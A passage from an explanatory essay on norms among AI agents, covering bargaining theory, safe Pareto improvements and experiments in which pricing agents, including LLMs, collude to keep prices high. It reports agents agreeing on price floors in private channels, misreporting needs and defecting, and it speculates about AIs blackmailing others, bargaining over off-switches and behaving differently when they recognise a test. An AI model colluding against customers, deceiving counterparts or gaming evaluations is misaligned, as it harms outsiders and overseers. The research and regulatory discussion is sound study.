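| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
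| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. But when both demand the desert, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. For example, in one equilibrium each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time. Under the old instructions, war then breaks out one time in sixteen, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these odds, because the new instructions benefit both countries if there is any chance of war and otherwise leave them no worse off.

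The commissions must pretend that a clash has a payoff of −3. If they counted its real payoff of 1, they would find that demanding the desert is always better than refraining, and would never give way. Each parliament must also make its instructions conditional on the other parliament doing the same, because otherwise one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about how the representatives play. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the zero point and scale of each player's payoffs. Under these assumptions, deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting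 Equilibria* (2025) applies the same approach to a third party who decides which game others will play. This would let a designer rank some mechanisms without predicting which equilibrium the agents will reach.

### Payments and outside bets

The desert example includes a harmless way to clash that nobody would normally use, which many conflicts lack. Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky has no such spare options and no safe Pareto improvement of this kind. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows that payments can help. The agents play a symbolic game in which, for example, each writes down B or S. The principals have already committed to what they will do and pay for each pair of notes.

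Applied to the running example, their conditions allow this improvement:

| Notes | Original payoffs | New payoffs | How the principals produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both B | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | Follow B |
| Both S | 2, 2 | 3, 2 | Follow B, and Alice pays Bob 1 |
| Different | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | Toss a coin between S and nothing, and Bob pays Alice 1 |

Alice's new payoff is always half her old one plus 2, and Bob's stays the same, so neither agent has a reason to write anything different than before. In the equilibrium where the agents choose at random, Alice's average payoff rises from 1.33 to 2.67 and Bob's remains 0.67.

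Alice gets all the gain, and no improvement of this type can give Bob any. Rule B already has the highest possible total, so its payoffs must stay at (4,1). Bob's payoff of 1 lies between his other possible payoffs, 0 and 2, so stretching his scale around 1 would lower the 0, and shrinking it would lower the 2. The improvement is safe for Bob, but he may well object that it is unfair.

The principals can share the gain by selling it to an outsider before the agents play. They always follow B, then use payments to give each agent what its note would have earned in the original game. This leaves a surplus of 5 when the notes differ, 1 when both say S, and nothing when both say B. A buyer who expects the agents to choose at random, as in the mixed equilibrium, would pay up to 3 for the right to this surplus. If the buyer pays 3, Alice and Bob split the price and are each 1.5 better off whatever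 happens, while the buyer bears the risk that the surplus will be smaller than the price. The scheme requires that the buyer cannot influence the agents, that the principals make no further commitments before the sale, and that nobody changes their expectations because of the price.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. Payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common and more valuable than earlier methods did. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because money lets each side claim more of the gain.

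### Would each side adopt such a change on its own?

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether principals would choose safe Pareto improvements independently, without first agreeing on one. In their scheme, each principal submits a program with an ordinary bargaining strategy and a set of fallback outcomes it would accept. The programs first work out what their ordinary strategies would produce. If that outcome is wasteful, they choose an efficient one from the outcomes in both fallback sets. If the sets don't overlap, the original outcome stands. This resembles norm-adaptive agents' search for a shared principle, but the programs look for a shared outcome and needn't agree on why it is fair.

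The programs could still fail by naming incompatible fallbacks. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that each principal's fallbacks should at least include outcomes that give the other side no more than it would get by conceding completely. In the running example, Alice's agent gets 2 if it concedes to S and Bob's gets 1 if it concedes to B, so the fallback is (2,1). An equal chance of B, S and nothing produces those averages. Bob seems to lose nothing by offering this fallback, because it gives Alice's agent no more than conceding would, and the same applies to Alice.

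They prove that neither principal loses in expectation by adding such outcomes, and that if both add them, each gets at least its fallback payoff. The proof assumes that the programs can read each other exactly, and that the principals know each other's payoffs and submit their programs independently. Each principal must also believe that adding the outcomes won't make the other's program bargain harder, and must choose to add them when indifferent. They cannot guarantee more than the fallback, because a principal who hopes for a better deal may refuse anything more generous to the other.

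The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three researchers worked, has since pointed out a flaw in the published program, which offers its fallback to any partner that uses the same kind of program, even one that bargains harder because of the offer. With an unconditional fallback of (2,1), Alice's agent gets 4 or 2 by insisting on B and 2 by giving way, while Bob's gets 2 or 1 by insisting on S and 1 by giving way. Both might as well insist every time. They would then always end up at (2,1), although either rule would make one of them better off and the other no worse off.

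The proposed fix is to offer the fallback only to a partner that demands no more than it would have without the offer. The Center thinks this will work but has not yet confirmed it formally. The fix also requires one program to verify what another would have done in different circumstances. Even that may not be enough, because an agent might demand 60% whether or not its partner takes part in the scheme, yet have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the partner would refuse. Researchers disagree about whether partners should object to this.

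The belief that nobody will punish the offer may also be wrong. Agents might base their demands on crude signs, such as whether a partner uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and demand more from those that do. Caspar Oesterheld has raised a more basic problem. Proving that a change is better than the agents' default behaviour doesn't prove that it is better than every other alternative, so a principal may still prefer something else.

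A *surrogate goal* might avoid some of these problems, because one side can adopt it alone. Bob could design his agent to care about a worthless dummy file and to give way to threats against it as readily as to threats against his real work. If the dummy is slightly easier to destroy, a threatener will target it instead, and carrying out the threat will do Bob no real harm. But Bob probably has to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. If he first decides how firmly his agent will resist threats and only then adds the dummy, he can choose a reckless level of resistance at no risk to himself, and others have less reason to accept the arrangement. A hasty commitment in a race could therefore prevent him from using a surrogate goal later, and so could a well-meant safety rule that forbids an AI system ever to change its goals.

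Agents could also agree to simulate a conflict and honour the result. For example, two countries might replace a war with a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning the territory as the war would have. But they would first have to agree on those chances, and each may know things about its own strength that the other cannot check.

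## When is there no rule that every agent would accept?

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, agents may disagree about which rule to adopt, even though both prefer either rule to none. Sometimes there is no rule that every agent prefers to having none. In pure conflict, such as chess, the agent that a new rule would hurt has no reason to accept it.

But few disputes are still pure conflict once the agents consider what happens without a rule. If two agents want the same computing cluster, every hour one uses is unavailable to the other. If they can't agree on how to divide the hours, though, each may try to lock the other out, which takes effort and may damage the cluster, so both could gain from agreeing on a division.

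### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states fight even though fighting harms both sides. Its model also fits two agents that can either divide a prize or fight over all of it. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the first agent would win a fight with probability 0.7, and each agent would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. The first agent expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a fight, and the second expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Both do better than fighting under any deal that gives the first agent between 0.6 and 0.8. These deals form the *bargaining range*.

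The range is as wide as the two costs combined. If each agent's cost of fighting were only 0.01, the range would shrink to between 0.69 and 0.71. Sabotage that uses few resources therefore leaves less room for a rule that both sides accept. An equal split is outside the range in either case, so a designer who wanted one would have to impose it.

Fearon assumes that neither side enjoys fighting. An AI agent's instructions can violate this assumption, as they did for Anchor, the simulated town resident instructed to create conflict. If the first agent gained 0.15 from the fight itself, it would refuse any share below 0.85, while the second would still concede at most 0.8, so no split would satisfy both. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* lists such conflict-prone preferences among the causes of conflict that better promises and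 disclosure cannot remove on their own.

### When both sides expect to win

The range can also disappear because of what the agents believe. If each thinks it would win with probability 0.7, each demands at least 0.6, and together they demand at least 1.2 of a prize worth 1. At least one must be too optimistic.

Fearon follows Harsanyi in arguing that rational parties with the same information would make the same estimate, so each side must know something the other does not. They could avoid a fight by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew far more than Russia did about how the two armies compared. Russia, confident that Japan would not dare attack, refused to compromise. Japan could not persuade Russia by announcing how good its army was, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it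 planned to win would have made winning harder.

Private information can lead to a fight even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose the first agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing what a fight would cost the second. It thinks every cost from 0 to 0.2 is equally likely. Demanding 0.7 is safe. Demanding 0.75 provokes a fight whenever the second agent's cost is below 0.05, which is a quarter of the time, but it earns the first agent 0.7125 on average, the most it can get. Asking the second agent about its costs doesn't help, because it would claim that they were low whatever they were. Fearon proves that such talk changes neither the demand nor the risk of a fight, unless the first agent chooses its demand at random. (Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem describes a similar loss in trade.)

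Software agents may have better ways to share information. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents that can read each other's programs. Such an agent can reveal what it knows on the condition that doing so won't leave it worse off. This addresses the problem, described in *Conditional Recall* (2025), that parties cannot credibly promise not to exploit what they learn. Hammond and colleagues suggest that an AI system could also commit to erasing private information, whereas people cannot forget at will. The other side would still need to know that no copy remained elsewhere.

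Other features of AI systems make disagreement more likely. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein notes that a benchmark score does not translate into a chance of winning a conflict, that AI systems' methods are opaque, and that they often behave unpredictably in new environments. He is writing about conflict between AI and humans, but one company's agent would have much the same trouble judging another's. Goldstein concedes that uncertainty need not cause disagreement, since both sides might be equally unsure, but disagreement can arise if they interpret the same evidence differently.

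Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that separately trained AI systems may acquire different starting beliefs from accidents of training, such as which opponents they met. One system's sincere threat could then look like a bluff to the other. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily help, because many starting beliefs are reasonable and experience may never settle which are right. This weakens Fearon's argument that disagreement requires private information, because that argument assumes both sides start from the same beliefs. Torges suggests that developers coordinate early, while they still can't tell which arrangement would favour whom.

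Agents may also lie about things that are easier to check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent competing for a shared resource can misreport its need for it, or build trust and then defect when the stakes are highest.

### Prizes that agents cannot divide

If one agent must get the whole cluster and the other nothing, they cannot agree on a share between 0.6 and 0.8. Either agent would rather fight than get nothing, so neither allocation is acceptable to both.

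Fearon doubts that many disputes are like this. The parties can usually pay each other, bring in another issue, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But custom can rule out such solutions. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon supposes that nobody thought of having the candidates reign in alternate years.

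Control over software is easier to divide than a throne, because an operator can allocate a computing cluster by the minute or grant access to one file at a time. But an agent's instructions can rule out a division that would otherwise be possible. Anthropic's three coding agents couldn't split the program's files among themselves because each had been told to rewrite the whole program in a different programming language.

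Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a deal is possible even when the prize is indivisible. A lottery with the same odds as a fight gives each agent an expected payoff 0.1 higher than fighting would. But if the first agent loses the draw, it has nothing and can still expect 0.6 from a fight, so it has a reason to fight anyway. Powell therefore regards indivisibility as a commitment problem, and compares the lottery to arbitration, which is useful only if it binds the loser. AI agents may have an advantage over states, because a platform operator that both agents trust could run the draw and transfer access automatically.

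### When power shifts

A deal can also fail because one agent will soon be stronger. Suppose each of two periods has a prize of 1, and whoever wins a fight in the first period takes both prizes. A fight reduces each agent's payoff by 0.1. The declining agent would win with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.1 in the second, so fighting now is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to it. If it waits, its rival can offer it the entire first prize. But the rival could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting in the second period, so it will leave the declining agent at most 0.2 of the second prize. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2, and the declining agent attacks.

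| | Declining agent | Rising agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| All of the first prize and 0.2 of the second | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| All of the first prize and 0.4 of the second | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Both agents prefer the outcome in the last row to fighting now. But once the second period arrives, the rising agent can get 0.8 by fighting and only 0.6 by keeping its promise, and the declining agent can foresee this. Better information would not help, because neither agent has misjudged the other's strength or motives. In Fearon's account, the declining side fears the peace it will later have to accept, rather than a future attack.

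Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the *bargaining surplus*, which is what a fight would destroy. Here, what the rising agent can secure by force grows by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8, while a fight now would destroy only 0.2. If the declining agent's chance of winning fell to 0.3 instead of 0.1, waiting could be worth up to 1.4 and a deal would be possible. Slowing a shift in power can therefore prevent a fight even if the shift eventually happens.

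Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow quickly and sometimes in jumps, particularly if AI systems improve themselves. Copying could shift power even faster, since an agent that gains access to more hardware can soon run more copies of itself. Goldstein proposes capping improvements in capability. Similarly, Fearon notes that a rising state may benefit from giving away some of its new strength, because this can prevent an attack. An agent might accept a limit on its copies for the same reason, if others could count them.

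Some concessions shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Goldstein sees the same problem in bargaining with an AI system over an off-switch or a right to improve itself, because any concession changes the two sides' strength in the next round.

An advantage to striking first can also make every deal unstable. Suppose the first agent wins 85% of the fights it starts and 55% of those the second agent starts. The first agent then needs at least 0.75 of the prize to refrain from attacking, and the second needs at least 0.35. These shares add up to more than the whole prize. The threat of later retaliation doesn't help if the victim is permanently locked out. Fearon thinks such extreme advantages are rare between states. They may be more common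 in a shared codebase, where changing a password can be enough to exclude a rival.

It is less certain how often shifting power causes conflict by itself. Fear of Russia's growing strength made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914, but Fearon thinks this fear probably led to war only in combination with other causes, such as private information.

### When an agent's objective changes

Fearon's model keeps each side's motives fixed, but a developer can change an AI agent's objective by retraining it. The model measures losses from fighting relative to the value of the prize. Suppose two agents agree that the first gets 0.62 of the cluster. An update then doubles how much the first agent values the cluster, while its losses from a fight stay the same. Its relative losses fall from 0.1 to 0.05, so the smallest share it will accept rises from 0.6 to 0.65. It now has a reason to break the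 agreement, although neither side has become stronger. It would still have accepted a share of 0.7 after the update, so a rule near the middle of the range is safer when objectives may change.

Retraining also makes an agent's record less informative, because the updated agent may have different objectives. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI agents may earn little trust anyway, partly because their owners can easily create and delete them.

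An agent that can change its objectives could also make more credible promises. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an advanced AI system might change its own goals in order to bargain better. In the two-period example, the rising agent gains 0.2 by breaking its promise. If it adopted a goal that penalized breaking the promise by more than 0.2, the declining agent could safely accept the deal. But others would need to see at least part of the agent's objective and be assured that nobody would change it back. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system could use the same ability to threaten and blackmail others.

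### Missing a deal that exists

Agents can also fail to find a rule that all of them would accept. AI systems might be good at finding one because they can consider many more possible deals than people can, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that they could also mediate. But experiments with language models show that fast negotiation is not enough.

In one negotiation in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), GPT-4o-mini was selling an item at a profit for any price above 30.9, and the buyer would have paid up to 51.6. The model opened at 90, refused to lower its price, and walked away after one counter-offer.

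Agents can reach an agreement and still miss a better one. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of agents agreed 96.2% of the time, after about six turns on average. Only 0.7% of the deals were Pareto-optimal, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value. On one issue, both sides wanted the same thing, but 76.6% of the deals left it out. The loss was similar whether agents disclosed information honestly (19.5%) or strategically (21.6%), so deception was not the main cause.

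In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups. One copy asked for a plan, a second proposed one plan for a vote, and a single "no" left every group with its fallback payoff. Two of the four plans would have benefited everyone, and the first copy always asked for one of these, but the proposer's plan passed in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31, about what random choice would produce. The voters approved all 37 proposals that helped everyone and vetoed all 83 that would have left one group worse off. A failed vote is therefore poor evidence that no acceptable rule exists.

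Dropping the veto would produce more agreements, but not necessarily ones that everyone accepts. In an earlier study that Ali describes, GPT-4.1 passed 15 of 24 offers under majority rule, and all 15 came at some group's expense. Under unanimity it passed only two, and both benefited all the groups.

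## What if a norm suits the agents and harms everyone else?

A norm can be stable, Pareto-optimal for the agents and acceptable to every one of them, yet still harm people outside the group, who have no vote and whose losses these criteria don't count. The clearest case is price-fixing, which is a form of *collusion*. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) defines collusion as undesired cooperative behaviour.

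### Two sellers and their customers

Suppose two agents sell identical items that cost them $1 each to supply, and each agent charges either $2 or $3. Of 100 customers, 80 would pay up to $4 and 20 would pay up to $2.50. Each customer willing to pay the lower price buys one item from the cheaper seller, and the sellers split these customers equally if their prices match. A buyer's gain is the most they would have paid minus the price.

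| | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Customers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both charge $2** | 50 | 50 | 170 |
| **Only the first charges $2** | 100 | 0 | 170 |
| **Only the second charges $2** | 0 | 100 | 170 |
| **Both charge $3** | 80 | 80 | 80 |

For the sellers, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging $3 counts as cooperation. If they meet repeatedly and use grim trigger, a seller that undercuts the other gains 20 once and loses 30 in every later round. The high price is therefore stable if the chance of another round is at least 0.4. The utilitarian, egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky standards also all select it if they count only the sellers. But it is the worst outcome for the customers, who lose 90 while the sellers together gain 60.

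Research on cooperation can also overlook people other than the agents. *CoopEval* counted high prices as cooperation in the traveller's dilemma, which makes sense because that game includes no customers. In an ordinary market, the contracts that helped the game's sellers cooperate would fix prices.

### How agents learn to keep prices high

Simple learning programs can find this norm by themselves. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. Each program kept a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each of 15 prices, given the prices both had charged in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes experimented, and updated the table after each round. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude,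 but they still earned 70–90% of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought.

High prices could also result from poor learning, so Calvano and colleagues call them collusion only when sellers reward high prices and punish cuts. Their programs did both. After a price cut, they charged less for a while and then gradually returned to the earlier price. Programs with no memory could not punish cuts, and they made only modest extra profits. Anagnou and Salge treat the high prices as a norm because identical markets settled on different prices depending on their history.

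With typical settings, these programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle into stable behaviour. Language models need no such training, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) showed with GPT-4 in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They told two agents to maximise long-run profit over 300 rounds but did not suggest colluding or avoiding price wars. The agents saw each other's prices but had no other way to communicate, and soon charged more than the competitive price.

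Small changes in the instructions affected prices. Agents reminded not to undermine profitability set higher prices than agents told that lower prices usually sell more, and they earned near-monopoly profits. Fish and colleagues also rewound some simulations and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. Prices then rose substantially, which suggests that reasoning about avoiding price wars was one cause of the high prices. The main results also held with GPT-5.2.

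The effect is stronger in some models than in others. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. On average, prices exceeded the competitive level under the first version of the instructions but not under the second.

Agents that can talk to each other may agree outright on prices. In August 2026 Anthropic described a pricing game with three to eight agents. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3, after one agent had warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

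When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence of it than an agreed minimum price, because competing sellers of identical goods may also charge the same price. Anthropic does not say how far above cost the agents' prices were.

### Warnings, damages and new competitors

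Garra tested three remedies. The first was a warning in the agents' instructions that somebody was monitoring the market. The second deducted damages from the agents' profits. The deduction grew with a seller's accumulated overcharges and with the chance of detection, which rose with the average price. The third added a seller that set prices at random around the competitive level.

The damages follow a model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In the model, a fixed fine does not change the price that a lasting cartel charges, because the fine is the same however high the price is. Damages that grow with the overcharge do lower the price.

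The table shows average prices in the last 50 rounds. An item cost 1 to supply, and a monopolist that owned both original sellers would have charged 1.93.

| Remedy | Told not to undermine profitability | Told that lower prices sell more | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Extra seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

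The warning removed more than half of the overcharge in the first column, and damages removed most of the rest. The agents did not know the formula for the damages and saw only their reduced profits. The extra seller had the largest effect, but it also took customers from the other two, so the competitive price was already lower. Garra calls the results exploratory because each condition had only seven runs. The damages relied on a competitive price that Garra could calculate from the simulation's demand formula, but a real regulator would have to estimate it.

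### A public regulator

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose a regulator whose rules, penalties and decisions are all public. They tested it in a market where two firms each decide how much of two products to make. Firms can collude in such a market by each taking one product and leaving the other to their rival. The regulator is a program that works as follows:

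1. It looks for warning signs in public market data, such as one firm dominating a product or both firms changing their output together.
2. It first warns a firm that shows these signs.
3. If the signs continue, it fines the firm 35%, then 75%, then 100% of its profit for the round, and at least $200 each time.
4. As a last resort, it suspends the firm from the market for a few rounds.
5. A firm earns a credit towards a lower fine after two consecutive rounds of improvement, and warnings and suspensions expire.

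As with other sanctions, the expected penalty must at least match the gain. In the two-seller example, each seller gains 30 per round by colluding, so a penalty with a 25% chance of being triggered must be at least 120.

The researchers compared this regulator with two alternatives, having no rules and having a ban on collusion written into the agents' instructions. Each condition had 90 runs, with three models playing against copies of themselves and against each other. The researchers graded collusion by how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than in the competitive equilibrium.

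| | No rules | Written ban | Public regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average combined profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The regulator reduced collusion in all six pairings of models, but it had to intervene in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

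These results probably overstate how well the regulator protects customers. It penalises specialisation and dominance, and the researchers measured the same two things. A firm could avoid both by making a little of each product while keeping total output low and prices high. Profits were 16% lower than with no rules, but fines account for part of the difference. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds, and they have not yet tested markets with more than two firms or with firms that can talk to each other.

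### Rewarding the first seller to defect

Another approach is to give colluding agents a reason to report each other. Many competition authorities waive the fine for the first company that confesses to a cartel. In a European case about truck prices, the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion this way.

Idowu and colleagues describe a version for pricing algorithms. The regulator promises to compensate the first seller that cuts its price for lost revenue, but only if its rivals then cut theirs to punish it. In the two-seller example, if the promise keeps a seller's later profits at 80 per round, a seller that undercuts gains 20 and loses nothing afterward. Both sellers then have a reason to cut first, and if they cut at the same time, the regulator pays nothing. But agents might take turns colluding and defecting to collect the payments.

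### How the law stood in late 2026

Calvano and colleagues point out that competition policy typically targets explicit agreements. If sellers agree on a minimum price in a private channel, that looks much like an explicit agreement. Sellers who match each other's prices to the penny on a public board are harder to prosecute, because they may never have exchanged a message.

US officials were unwilling to let companies blame their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior enforcement official at the Department of Justice, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Private lawsuits were also accumulating. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) describes a proposed class action accusing gas station operators, including Walmart and BP, of using an AI tool to inflate pump prices. McDonald's faced a federal antitrust suit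 in October, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Lawsuit Joins Widespread Legal Challenges to AI Pricing Algorithms* (2026).

New York had tried to regulate the software's advice directly, with a law that forbade landlords to set rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". On September 29, 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked that provision at the request of RealPage, which sells such software. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, explains that the judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech, which American law protects even when a program generates it. She thought the state would probably fail to show a reasonable fit between the ban and its purpose, but called the decision close. New York then asked her to reconsider, and RealPage urged her not to, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo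 For Blocked Software Law*.

### Why cooperation and collusion look alike

All these remedies require somebody to recognise collusion. If the fishing companies on a shared lake agree to halve their catch, they may be saving the fish or making fish scarce and expensive. The agreement, monitoring and punishment for cheating could be identical in both cases.

AI companies face a similar dispute. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, users have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to slow down AI development. Such an agreement might make AI safer, but it also commits competitors to holding back a product.

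The mechanisms that help agents cooperate usefully work equally well for collusion. Anthropic suggests that a central forum, where agents agree on shared protocols, might prevent failures such as the flooded job queue. But in its pricing game, agents used a private channel to fix prices. A reputation system that exposes thieves can also expose sellers that undercut the others, and a contract can penalise a price cut as easily as a broken promise.

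Idowu and colleagues list ways to take these devices away, such as restricting messages, hiding agents' identities, and delaying information about rivals' actions. They acknowledge that such restrictions also hinder legitimate cooperation. Prices are especially hard to hide from rival sellers when customers need to see them.

### Telling the two apart

A platform could limit what agents may agree on. Sellers' agents could agree on delivery formats or share fraud warnings, for example, but not discuss prices or output. Such a rule is fairly easy to check and would rule out the price floors in Anthropic's game. It would not stop agents from matching public prices, and it would forbid the catch limit that saves the lake unless the platform made an exception.

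Calvano and colleagues test for collusion by checking whether agents punish price cuts. This distinguishes collusion from bad pricing but not from conservation, because fishing companies that protect a shared lake must also punish cheats.

A more direct test is to include outsiders in the welfare function. In the two-seller example, the total gain of sellers and customers is 270 at a price of $2 and 240 at $3, so the utilitarian standard now selects $2, but only because 20 customers stop buying at $3. If all 100 customers would pay up to $4, the total would be 300 at either price. The standard would then not rule out a norm of charging $3 instead of $2, which moves 100 from the customers to the sellers.

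A stricter rule would allow agents to adopt a norm only if it leaves outsiders no worse off than they would be without it. This rule forbids price-fixing in both versions of the example. It also forbids the catch limit if the limit raises fish prices this year, unless the calculation includes the fish that customers can buy later. Somebody has to decide how far ahead to look and which outsiders count. Someone also has to report the outsiders' losses, and may exaggerate them.

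The sellers will not choose either standard, so a platform or regulator has to impose one. For ordinary goods, a test based on harm to customers seems better than a list of forbidden topics, because it also covers collusion without messages. But it requires an estimate of what prices would be without collusion, and Idowu and colleagues warn that this may be unknown for new kinds of agent markets. Similar prices do not prove coordination, since agents built on the same model may set similar prices without responding to each other.

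A platform might estimate the competitive price by running copies of the agents in a simulated market where they cannot see past prices. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, programs without memory priced almost competitively. But language models might behave differently if they recognised the test, and a company that expected such a test would have a reason to train its agents to recognise it and behave differently in it.
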